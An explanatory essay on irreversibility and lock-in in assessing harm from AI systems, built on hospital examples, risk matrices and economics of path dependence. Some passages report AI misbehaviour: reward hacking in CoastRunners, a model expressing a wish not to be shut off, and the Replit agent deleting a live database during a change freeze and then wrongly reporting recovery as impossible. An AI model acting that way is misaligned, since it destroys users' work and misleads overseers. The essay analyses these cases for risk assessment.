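# Irreversibility and Lock-in in Judging the Severity of Harm from AI Systems

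## Severity, likelihood and AI systems that change their surroundings

Risk assessment means working out what harm an activity could do and how much effort should go into preventing it. For AI systems, as for machinery and medicines, assessors usually ask how bad each possible harm would be and how likely it is. A harm is irreversible when nobody can return the people it affects to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Lock-in is a self-reinforcing process that makes a state of affairs harder to leave the longer it lasts. Both matter for AI systems that run for months with little supervision and change the people and organisations around them, but people who write risk frameworks have not settled where either belongs in an assessment.

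Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to manage patient records, and one morning the system deletes 10,000 of them. In one case the hospital has a backup, and staff restore every record by the next day. In the other there is no backup, and the records are lost permanently. That morning, the same number of patients are affected in both cases, the same number of appointments are cancelled, and doctors cannot look up allergies. Suppose the deletion is also equally likely in both cases, say a one in a hundred chance in any year. It would be odd to give these two harms the same risk score, but the usual scoring method does not specify whether their scores should differ.

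### How a risk score comes about

The basic terms come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A vat of acid is a hazard even if no one goes near it, but the risk it poses depends partly on who does. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

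AI systems can damage more than health, property and the environment, so an assessor may start from a harm taxonomy, a list that sorts possible harms by kind. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which Australian government bodies use when they plan to adopt AI, lists eight kinds, including unfair discrimination, demeaning stereotypes, harm to privacy and loss of public confidence in government. A taxonomy serves as a checklist but does not rank one harm against another.

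Magnitude is how bad a harm is while it lasts and how many people it affects. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs in a stated period. Severity is the overall seriousness of a harm if it occurs. The two hospital cases make it unclear whether severity depends on magnitude alone or also on the prospects of repair.

A common way to combine severity and likelihood is a risk matrix, a grid with one along each side. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* includes the following matrix, in which "consequence" means severity.

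| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

An assessor picks a row and a column and reads off the cell. (The same page also uses "severity" for the result, so the word can mean an input or the output.) An assessor who considers only the morning's disruption at the hospital might rate the loss of records Major and Unlikely, which gives Medium with or without a backup. If the assessor also counts the lack of a backup, the permanent loss moves down one row to Severe, and Severe with Unlikely gives High. Under the agency's 2025 guidance, a government body must take extra steps when a risk is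 rated high, including putting a governance body in charge of high-risk AI. But in every other column of this grid, Major and Severe have the same rating, so moving down a row would not change the result. This is one of several faults of risk matrices.

Whether the assessor may count the missing backup under the 2025 guidance depends on the kind of harm. For access to government services, the description of a Minor consequence mentions reversible problems and the description of a Severe one mentions irreversible problems. For unfair discrimination, no level mentions whether the harm can be reversed. ISO/IEC instead count the possibility of avoiding or limiting a harm as part of its probability. A backup is arguably a way to limit harm, so the hospital that has one would correctly get a lower score, but for the wrong reason. Its harm would be rated less likely, even though its records vanish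 exactly as often as the other hospital's.

### Agentic systems and harms that build up

Everything in the hospital example happens on one morning, and a matrix copes well enough with that. Some harms from AI systems have no such date. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, gave this worry the form that later work has taken up. They did not try to draw a line between agents and other software. Instead they named four characteristics, each a matter of degree, and argued that a system has more agency the more of them it combines:

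- *Underspecification*: how far the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict over a long horizon.

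Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, and the user may have no way to specify which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots work for long stretches without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they make, so the paper calls them autonomous but not agentic.

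*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used the four characteristics to decide which systems belonged in a public database of agents, and found 67. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), drew on the same work for a revised set of criteria. One of these requires that an agent can make substantial changes to its environment, which in practice meant having write access to a computer and being able to choose its own tools. An agent can meet this criterion just by editing a file, but the environment that matters for lock-in also includes institutions and people's habits.

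In their 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues base most of their argument about harm on two definitions. A systemic harm pervades society, and a delayed harm has a cause that takes effect only after some time. They add that systems making low-stakes decisions can produce both, because actions that each look unimportant can together be "destructive, long-lasting, and hard to fix." Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have raised housing costs across the United States.

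Imagine that the hospital also has an AI system for bookings, and that each week half a per cent of the remaining telephone bookings move to the system's app. This is a nuisance for patients who cannot use the app, but no assessor would rate one week's shift above Insignificant. After two years, about 41 per cent of the telephone bookings have moved. The matrix has no way to add the weeks together, so the rating depends on whether the assessor chose to rate one week of the system's decisions or its whole period of use.

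Systemic or delayed harms are not necessarily irreversible. A billing error that surfaces after a year is a delayed harm, but a refund may put it right. A fault in software that half the country uses can be systemic, but an update can fix it. The claim that a harm is hard to fix needs its own evidence. In 2023 that evidence was thin. Chan and colleagues said only that the rent algorithm "might" have contributed, and they reported findings on both sides about social media's part in polarisation and poor mental health. Delay does, however, give a change time to spread before anyone responds to it.

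### Why a system may change its surroundings

A persistent optimizer is a system that keeps choosing actions to raise some measure over a long period. ("Choosing" describes the computation and implies no intention.) Such a system may change the people, institutions or infrastructure it works among, which is called environment-shaping. This can happen when the system is scored on its total over many weeks rather than on the current week alone, because an action can then also raise the total by leaving the surroundings in a state where later actions score higher.

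Suppose the hospital scores its booking system on how many appointments patients keep. In any week the system can send reminders, which yields 10 extra kept appointments. Or it can spend a week steering patients to the app, which yields only 6 that week but raises the yield of reminders to 11 in every later week, because patients with the app are easier to reach. Over *n* weeks, sending only reminders yields 10*n* extra kept appointments, while steering patients in the first week and then sending reminders yields 6 + 11(*n* − 1), or 11*n* − 5. Reminders alone yield more over periods shorter than five weeks, the two policies tie at five, and steering first yields more over longer periods. Over a year the totals are 520 and 567. A system that optimises over the year will therefore change how patients deal with the hospital, even though nobody asked it to.

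This can happen only if the system's actions can alter its surroundings, the altered surroundings affect its later scores, and its training or planning gives weight to those scores. The system must also find an action that raises its scores in this way. Underspecification makes that easier because it leaves the choice of means open. Chan and colleagues recall a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It left the track and went in circles, which scored well, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

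Chan and colleagues also discuss instrumental goals, which are useful as steps towards other goals. Money and influence help with so many ends that systems with different objectives might pursue them. Their evidence was an experiment by Perez and colleagues (2022), in which more reinforcement learning (training by reward) made a language model more often express a wish for wealth, or for its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it in the world.

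Long-running systems are now ordinary products. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents as of the end of 2025. Six came from business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, where a new email or a change in a database can start an agent that then works with no person involved. The researchers found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, but they read public documents and did not test the products, so an undocumented way may exist. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents*, a developers' guide from November 2026, describes agents that run indefinitely but are idle most of the time. An event or a timer activates them, and they do a piece of work, save a record of what happened for next time and become idle again.

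An agent that runs persistently is not necessarily a persistent optimizer. If it wakes only to answer emails, it may treat each one as a separate task, with no objective measured over months. Most organisations also keep their agents under close control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which consulted companies in insurance, finance and online retail, among others, found two main uses in mid-2026: internal assistants whose output a person or a program can check, and customer-facing agents with narrow duties and strict guardrails. Consumers took more risks, running open-ended agents such as OpenClaw that no risk department had approved. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning are a closer match to the persistent optimizer, though they are older and less discussed. According to Chan and colleagues, Meta, YouTube and Spotify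 were already using them by 2023, and systems that optimise engagement over long periods have an incentive to change what users want.

When surroundings do change, the system's pursuit of its goal need not be the cause. Suppose the hospital's telephone line has closed. The system may have steered patients to the app because having them there raised its score. Or the closure may have been a side effect that did nothing for the score. In that case, the system sent reminders through the app only because that was the cheapest channel, patients gradually moved to the app, and the hospital shut a line that hardly anyone rang. Or the hospital's managers may have bought the system to save on telephone staff, in which case the software did what its owners chose.

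We can distinguish these explanations by imagining that the system's score stays the same whichever channel patients use, so that steering them no longer raises it. If the system was steering patients to serve its goal, it would stop. If the change was a side effect, the system would send reminders as before and the shift in channels would continue. If the managers wanted the line closed, they would look for another way to close it.

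A patient without a smartphone is harmed equally in all three cases, but the work needed to undo the harm differs. If the system scores higher by steering patients away from the telephone line, a reopened line will lose its callers again until someone changes the measure or switches the system off. If the loss of callers is a side effect, adding a telephone number to each reminder may be enough, and nothing in the system's objective works against that repair. If managers wanted the line closed, overcoming their opposition is a task for regulators or patients' groups.

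Critics of the word "agency" fear that it excuses people like these managers. Chan and colleagues reply that companies, developers and regulators remain responsible whatever the software does, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. In practice the explanations also overlap. If managers notice that the system is steering patients and leave the measure unchanged because they like the savings, they have made the system's strategy their own choice. A record of the system's actions would look the same before and after they noticed.

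## What it means for a harm to be irreversible

Suppose the hospital regrets closing its telephone line. An engineer can reconnect it in an afternoon, but a manager needs months to hire and train people to answer it. Meanwhile, a patient who could not use the app may have missed a cancer screening, so doctors found her tumour too late to cure it. If asked whether closing the line was reversible, the engineer, the manager and the patient could each answer differently and all be right, because each has a different loss in mind.

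Researchers also often leave the word undefined. Much of the writing on the concept comes from environmental science. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that substantively used "reversible" or "irreversible". Of those 91, 74.7 per cent gave no definition.

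### Five things to state

The claim that a harm is irreversible is incomplete until the person making it has stated five things:

- *What someone would have to restore.* The telephone line, access to appointments and a patient's health are different losses.
- *For whom.* A wrong charge of £500 is a nuisance to a patient with savings. A tenant without savings may lose her flat over it, and a refund next month will not get the flat back.
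- *By whom.* A patient may have no way to correct her own record, while a clerk can do it in a minute.
- *By when.* Records that come back after an operation are no use to the surgeon.
- *At what cost.* With enough money, staff can rebuild almost any database whose sources survive.

The answer can change when any one of these changes. Suppose the hospital that lost 10,000 records had no backup but kept the paper originals. At 20 minutes a record, retyping them takes about 3,300 hours. Five clerks working 35 hours a week would need 19 weeks, and fifty would need just under two. If the hospital must have the records within two weeks, the loss is reversible if it can pay fifty clerks but irreversible if it can pay only five. Even fifty clerks may be too slow for a patient who needs the full record for surgery tomorrow and whose file is among the last to be retyped.

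The first item is hard to settle because people disagree about what counts as getting something back. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system. By that definition, the retyped records are a full restoration, since doctors can use them just as they used the old ones. But Verbruggen adds that whether a substitute is adequate depends on how much people value a thing's identity relative to its function. A typed copy of a letter that a dying patient wrote to her children doesn't replace the original in the way that a retyped list of allergies does.

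Definitions of irreversibility that leave out repair by people, or set an odd deadline for recovery, give strange results outside the field they came from. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Both count only recovery through natural processes. That may suit a glacier, but it would make the deletion of a hospital's records irreversible even if the hospital had a perfect backup, because restoring a backup is not a natural process. The panel's fifth report calls a change irreversible if recovery takes much longer than the change itself took, while the sixth compares recovery time with the timescale of interest. A deletion that takes a minute to make and a day to repair would count as irreversible by the older time test. By the newer one, the answer depends on whether the assessor decides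 that minutes or months matter.

Sunstein (2008) suggests in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that there may be no clear line between reversible and irreversible harms, only a continuum of expense. Verbruggen measures this expense with "revoking costs", the costs of undoing an action, which depend on when someone tries to undo it. An assessment that gives one figure for the cost of repair should therefore also say when the repair would take place.

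### The objection that everything is irreversible

In one sense every event is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. Similarly, a hospital can restore its records from a backup, but the morning's disruption still happened. An assessor cannot use "irreversible" in this sense to distinguish one harm from another, because it applies to all of them.

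The objection confuses several meanings of "irreversible". Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes things or also evaluates them. In thermodynamics, irreversibility is normal, and Buhr and colleagues note that physicists use the term neutrally. Milk stirred into tea does not separate again, and nobody considers this a harm. In economics, as Sunstein explains, an investment is irreversible when the investor cannot recover the money, such as money spent on advertising. A doctor who calls kidney damage irreversible means that the kidney will not work properly again, not that time passes.

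The legal scholar J.B. Ruhl (2007) grants the objection's premise that nobody can unwind time, but denies that much follows from it. In *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, a blog post that drew on discussions with Manson, he argues that the practical question is how hard it would be to return a system to approximately the course it was on before. He also points out that an irreversible change need not be bad. Learning to read, for example, is hard to undo, but few people would want to undo it.

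A better reply to the objection is that an irreversible harm, in the sense that matters to an assessor, is the loss of something people value and cannot replace. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they mean that the species was unique and that no sum of money is the same kind of thing. Being unique does not make it infinitely valuable. Kai Spiekermann's chapter *Irreversible Loss* (2022) also answers the charge that the notion is empty, and argues that people have reasons to care about preserving some goods even beyond their own lives. On this view, Jones has lost very little, because he can work tomorrow afternoon. A patient who spends a year in pain because a system dropped her from a waiting list has lost something that no later year replaces. The reply therefore counts some lost time as irreversible harm, which seems right.

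If we accept this reply, "irreversible" is no longer a purely factual word, because two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether a substitute is good enough. An assessor could also make almost any harm look final or temporary by choosing how to describe it. Sunstein observes that a decision to build a highway in May is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough, since nobody can do anything else with the land that May, even if the government later removes the road. It is safer to ask the people affected what they valued, write that down, and only then consider whether anyone can give it back.

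### Impossible, too expensive, or simply not done

A harm is strictly irreversible when no amount of time and money could restore what people lost. It is practically irreversible when restoration is possible in principle but would take more time, money or cooperation than anyone can be expected to supply. Ruhl's "high-resistance irreversibility" is an extreme form of practical irreversibility, in which the effort needed may exceed what a whole society can manage. Buhr and colleagues draw a similar line between "categorical" irreversibility, where no reversal is possible, and "relative" irreversibility, which holds on the timescales that concern people. Their examples of categorical irreversibility include severe water pollution, which seems misplaced because people can often clean polluted water if someone pays for the work.

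Medicine has moved the boundary of strict irreversibility even for death, which seems the plainest case. Molina Pérez (2022), in *Brain death debates*, points out that most cardiac and respiratory arrests were irreversible in the 19th century, before doctors developed resuscitation, but can now be reversed. He calls such a loss relatively irreversible, because it depends on the skill, equipment and money at hand. A loss is absolutely irreversible only if no present or future technology could ever reverse it, and nobody knows where that limit lies. In 2019 researchers pumped fluid through the brains of pigs four hours after decapitation, and some of the neurons still responded to electrical stimulation. This falls far short of reviving a pig, and for anyone assessing a harm today, death is still as irreversible as a harm can be. But because the absolute limit is unknown, "strictly irreversible"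 usually means "not reversible by any known method".

Molina Pérez separates both kinds of irreversibility from permanence. A loss of function is permanent if it will not reverse by itself and doctors who could reverse it won't, for instance because the patient refused treatment in advance. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* retells a case that the philosopher Marquis devised to show why the difference matters. Joe's heart stops. Fred, a doctor beside him, could revive him but refuses because Joe is a rival. If "permanent" meant the same as "irreversible", Joe would already have been dead and Fred would have done nothing wrong.

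The same mistake is easy to make with AI systems. If the hospital has a backup but its managers decide that restoring the patients' records is not worth £20,000, the records are permanently lost because of that decision. If the managers call the loss irreversible, they hide the fact that they could have chosen differently. Buhr and colleagues make the same point about damaged ecosystems, where "irreversible" sometimes means that the people involved have decided that the effects are too costly to reverse.

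Practical irreversibility is open to this abuse because it depends on a judgement about what we can expect anyone to supply. A village clinic may be unable to afford a £20,000 repair that a hospital chain could easily afford. An assessor who calls a harm practically irreversible should therefore say what the repair would cost and who has declined to pay for it, so that other people can challenge the judgement.

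### Ending a harm, restoring what it took, and compensating for it

Suppose a bank's automated system wrongly refuses a woman a £10,000 loan for a delivery van, and six months later the bank finds the error and lends her the money. The loan ends the refusal, but whether it also restores her earlier position depends on what happened in between. It very nearly does if the same van is still for sale and she had no work lined up, but not if she needed the van for a contract that has since gone to a competitor. In that case, the bank might pay her the profit she would have made. This restores her bank balance, because any pound can replace another, but she still lacks the customers she would have met on the job. Anything the bank pays her for those is compensation, which is something of value given in place of what she lost.

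People can stop a harm, undo it, or compensate for it without doing the other two. Switching off a system that has published someone's diagnosis ends the publication but doesn't restore the person's privacy. Staff might restore a hospital's records every night while a faulty program goes on deleting them every day. A company might pay compensation for a harm while continuing to cause it.

Some writers count compensation as a form of reversal. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, rank eleven categories of harm by irreversibility and place financial and occupational harm last, because restitution, new jobs, insurance or welfare can mostly reverse it. Restitution does return lost money, but welfare only helps someone live without the job she lost, and an insurance payout after a death does not reverse the death. If compensation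 counted as reversal, harms that courts and insurers know how to price would look more reversible than others, regardless of whether the victims recovered.

It is also often harder to tell whether compensation is enough than whether restoration is complete. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable when something can be done about it but falls short, or when outsiders may never know whether it does. Staff can check a restored record against the original line by line, but a judge who awards £5,000 to someone whose diagnosis was published has nothing similar to check the sum against.

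### Magnitude, persistence, delay and detection

Irreversibility is easy to confuse with other properties that make a harm worrying, such as its size, how long it takes to appear, how hard it is to detect, and its persistence, which is how long it lasts if nobody acts to end it. A reversible harm can rank high on any of these, and an irreversible harm can rank low, as the following hospital cases show.

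| Property | High, but the harm is reversible | Low, but the harm is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | All 10,000 records vanish for a day, and staff restore them from a backup. | A dentist relies on a wrong entry and removes one healthy wisdom tooth. |
| Persistence | An overcharge would stay on an account for ever if nobody acted, but the hospital refunds it with interest. | A booking error keeps a daughter from her father's bedside for an hour, and he dies in that hour. |
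| Delay | A wrong stock figure makes the hospital order too many bandages two years later, and the supplier takes them back. | The system emails a diagnosis to a patient's employer, who reads it within a minute. |
| Difficulty of detection | A rounding error adds a penny to each bill, an auditor finds it after months of work, and the hospital repays everyone. | A wrong dose kills a patient in front of the ward staff. |

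Sunstein gives the loss of a wisdom tooth as an example of an irreversible loss that needs no special precautions. Elsewhere, he separates magnitude from reversibility less carefully. To show that irreversibility makes a harm more serious, he compares pollution that kills 200 people with pollution that makes 200 people ill. But death is also a far greater harm than most illnesses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of irreversibility. A fairer test would compare two equally bad illnesses, only one of which is curable.

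Persistence is the property that writers most often treat as part of reversibility. Verbruggen counts the duration of impacts as one of three variables that determine how reversible a change is, along with revoking costs and substitutability. But an overcharge and a leaked diagnosis can both last indefinitely if nobody acts, and they differ because action helps only with the overcharge. Khan and Prithula discuss duration separately from irreversibility. They also list delay and invisibility among the factors that shape how harms develop, but treat neither as a harm in itself.

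These properties affect one another. If the hospital keeps each backup for 30 days and nobody notices a deletion until day 40, the loss has become irreversible because it was hard to detect. The hospital could keep backups for a year, which would make the loss easier to reverse but no easier to notice. It could also install an alarm that sounds whenever records disappear, so that staff would notice the deletion within the 30 days. An assessor who had combined detection and reversibility into one rating could not tell which of these the hospital needed.

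### Backups, secrets and extinct species

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far anyone can undo them. It sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might satisfy only the first requirement.

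Even a simple action can meet these requirements in one setting and fail them in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in an ordinary text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. An assessor therefore cannot rate the reversibility of closing a tab without knowing the browser and the type of text field.

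A leaked secret fails the requirement about outsiders, and Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even if someone can delete the message afterwards. Nobody can make the recipients forget. But an irreversible disclosure doesn't always cause an irreplaceable loss. If the hospital's system leaks a password and nobody has used it yet, staff can change it, and the new password will keep intruders out as well as the old one did. If the system leaks a patient's diagnosis, she can't change the diagnosis, and nobody can replace what she has lost.

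Buhr and colleagues class extinction as categorically irreversible, but they mention that developers of "de-extinction" technologies claim to be able to overcome it. If a developer bred an animal with nearly the same genes as a lost species, whether that reversed the extinction would depend on what people wanted back. A zoo might be satisfied, but someone who valued the wild population would still have lost it, because the new animal would have no parents of its kind to learn from and its old habitat might be gone.

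The hardest case is a restoration that works as intended but does new damage. Waghmare and Sufi ran tests in which an agent edited a file and a colleague later edited another paragraph of it. When they restored the whole file from a saved copy, the colleague's work disappeared in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work in all four. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row someone had since added, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. These were small constructed tests, so they do not show how often this happens in practice.

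Such a restoration reverses the harm to the file's owner but harms the colleague. The longer people have been building on a changed state, the more of them a full return to the old one will hurt. If the hospital scrapped its app and went back to telephone bookings, patients who now depend on the app would be the ones missing appointments. An assessor who states for whom a harm is reversible therefore has to account for people who had nothing to do with the original harm.

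### A deletion that only seemed final

People can also be wrong about whether they can undo something. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent then generated a message that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote on 19 July that the agent's output had described recovery as impossible because every version of the database had been destroyed, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune described the recovery as manual, so the accounts differ on the method, but both report that he got the data back.

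The loss was reversible even while Lemkin believed it was permanent, and he could restore the data himself within about a day. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback function, which covers database changes and discards everything done after the saved point, including the user's own edits. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and that a user could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack also doubted that a quickly built test project counted as a production database, and noted that Lemkin had not published the full sequence of events. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how much damage coding agents do, but better evidence that an agent's account of its own mistake is a poor guide to whether anyone can repair it. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's message.

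Someone who wrongly believes that data is lost may give up on recovery and let a provider's backups expire, which makes the loss real. The opposite mistake is to count on a recovery that does not work. In a draft list of agent actions, Waghmare and Sufi rated a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, as fully restorable with a standard undo command. Their tests confirmed this in ordinary cases. But when the agent made the commit halfway through merging two versions, the same command restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. Both this error and Lemkin's underestimate of his chances of recovery were discovered only when somebody tried the recovery.

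## How lock-in makes a series of reversible steps hard to undo

A deletion or a leak is a single action that someone either can or cannot undo, but the hospital's telephone line disappeared gradually. Patients moved to the app a few at a time, and any of them could have gone back to phoning the following week. As calls fell, the hospital kept fewer staff to answer them, waits grew longer, and more patients gave up and downloaded the app. Once the managers shut the line, patients who changed their minds could no longer go back to phoning.

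Each patient could undo their own decision to stop phoning the hospital, but no single patient could undo the combined effect of those decisions. The hospital will not hire telephone staff without callers, and patients will not call a line that nobody answers, so restoring the telephone service requires many people to change course at about the same time.

### Lock-in, path dependence, switching cost and hysteresis

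The hospital's case counts as lock-in because the process reinforced itself and made it increasingly hard to go back to the telephone. Fewer callers led to longer waits, which led to even fewer callers. Some economists use the term for the settled outcome instead of the process.

Path dependence is a wider idea than lock-in. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of the economists' debate, Puffert defines it as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, not only on current conditions. A man who parted his hair on the left on a whim as a boy may still do so at sixty. His parting depends on history, but he is hardly locked in, because he can comb it the other way tomorrow.

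A switching cost is what it takes to leave a state at a given moment, including money, retraining and the effort of getting other people to move too. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the usual condition for leaving: the gain from the new technology, with later gains counted for less, must exceed the switching cost. Under lock-in the switching cost keeps rising, so a high cost alone is not lock-in. Rewiring a hospital, for example, is expensive this year but will be about as expensive next year.

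Hysteresis means that removing the cause of a change does not bring the old state back. Suppose patients switch from the telephone to the app when the telephone wait exceeds ten minutes. Having learned to use the app, they return to the telephone only when the wait falls below two minutes. If the wait is now five minutes, they may be using either channel, depending on which threshold the wait last crossed. Those thresholds could stay the same for ever, so hysteresis does not require lock-in either.

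The economic historian Paul David brought these ideas to wide attention. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), he named three conditions that can together produce lock-in: parts that must fit one another, benefits that grow as more people use the same thing, and investments that owners cannot easily recover. Railways meet all three. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement must fit whatever is still in use. A railway can therefore replace all its original equipment and still keep the original distance between its rails.

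### Arthur's model of adoption

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how leaving a technology can gradually become harder without anyone making a large or final decision. He imagined two technologies, A and B, and a long line of adopters who each pick one in turn and keep it. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds a little to its value, because producers learn from experience or users benefit from one another. The numerical example that Puffert reproduces uses the following values.

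| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Adopter who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

A newcomer who prefers B gives up 2 points by choosing A, but gains 0.1 for each adopter in A's lead. These cancel out when A leads by 20. Once A leads by more than 20, she chooses A, and so does everyone after her, because each choice widens the lead. The same happens in reverse if B gets that far ahead.

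Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each adopter, like a running count of heads and tails. Either technology is equally likely to win, and on average 441 people choose before one of them is 21 ahead. (With a fair coin, the count takes *n*² tosses on average to move *n* away from zero.) The adopter who takes A's lead from 20 to 21 has no reason to notice anything special, because she is picking the technology she prefers, just as earlier adopters with her tastes did.

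While A's lead is 20 or less, the next person who prefers B will choose it without a subsidy, which reverses one step. Beyond 20, she will choose B only if someone pays her to. At a lead of 21, a subsidy of just over 0.1 points is enough. At a lead of 100, A is worth 8 points more to her than B, so the subsidy has to be at least 8. Each further adopter of A raises the required subsidy by only 0.1 points.

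Paying only the newcomers who prefer B keeps the lead steady on average, because the other half prefer A and still choose it. To shrink the lead, a government would also have to pay the newcomers who prefer A, each of whom needs 12 points when the lead is 100. If it pays every newcomer just enough to choose B until the lead falls to 20, the expected bill is about 484 points from a lead of 100 and about 1,989 from a lead of 200. Doubling the lead therefore roughly quadruples the cost of undoing it.

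*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which sets out an early version of the model, warns that a small subsidy for the lagging technology has no effect after lock-in, while a large one can tip the whole market and drive out the technology that was ahead. A government that wants both road and rail freight to survive therefore has little room for error in setting the subsidy.

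Lock-in is not inevitable in this framework. Arthur also considered technologies that become less attractive as more people adopt them, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. New adopters then tend to choose whichever technology is behind, so the two share the market. They may also share it if the benefits of adoption level off.

### When lock-in is a harm

In the example above, lock-in to A disappoints the people who prefer B, but lock-in to B would have disappointed just as many. Arthur devised another example in which everyone would be better off with B in the long run. A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. B is worth only 4 points at first but gains 0.3. The first newcomer picks A, which makes A still more attractive to the next, and nobody ever adopts B. If 100 people adopt A, they receive 1,495 points in total. They would have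 received 1,885 from B.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that this happens only if nobody foresees it, or if nobody who does can profit from it. They point out that technologies often have owners, who can attract early adopters at a loss and recover the money later. With Arthur's numbers, an owner of B who acted at the start would need to subsidise only the first 20 adopters, at a total cost of 63 points. After that, newcomers would get at least as much from B as from A, which would still have no adopters. The hundredth adopter would get 33.7 points from B against 10 from A, so the owner could charge later adopters far more in total than she had spent on subsidies.

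Liebowitz and Margolis therefore separate three degrees of path dependence. Suppose the hospital once chose between two booking apps and would now find it expensive to change. If the apps were equally good, this is first-degree path dependence, because the early choice determined the outcome but left nobody worse off. If the rejected app later proved better and nobody could have known, it is second-degree. It is third-degree only if people knew which app was better and had a feasible way to get it, but ended up with the worse one. They regard the first two degrees as common, and argue that only the third, which they doubt happens often, shows that a market has failed.

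Their best-known dispute with David was about the QWERTY keyboard. On David's account, its designers were partly trying to stop an early typewriter's keys from jamming. Typing schools then happened to teach touch-typing on it, offices bought the machines typists knew, and typists learned the layout offices had. August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s never caught on, although David repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting.

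In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert, reviewing the dispute, partly agrees with each side. The experiments behind the dramatic claims for the Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put its advantage over QWERTY at 2 to 6 per cent at most, though the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. Puffert accepts that retraining would probably cost more than it gained. But Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about the typing schools, so QWERTY may well have become the standard by historical accident, even if typists have lost little by it.

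Laboratory evidence also gives Liebowitz and Margolis some support. In experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, the market always moved to the better platform, according to Hossain's university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2010). However, second-degree path dependence arises because people cannot compare the options as they can in a laboratory.

The objection is useful for assessing harm because it shows that lock-in has to be compared with the alternatives. Lock-in harms people only if they lost an alternative that was better for them and that they could actually have had. If the hospital is stuck with an app as good as any other, its patients have lost nothing so far.

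But an assessor should not accept all of Liebowitz and Margolis's position. They say that a second-degree outcome is not inefficient in any meaningful sense, given what people knew. That may clear the hospital's managers of blame, but patients who could have had a better app are still worse off. Puffert adds that the three degrees don't account for who gains and who loses. An app may save the hospital more than the patients who cannot use it lose, but those patients still bear the loss.

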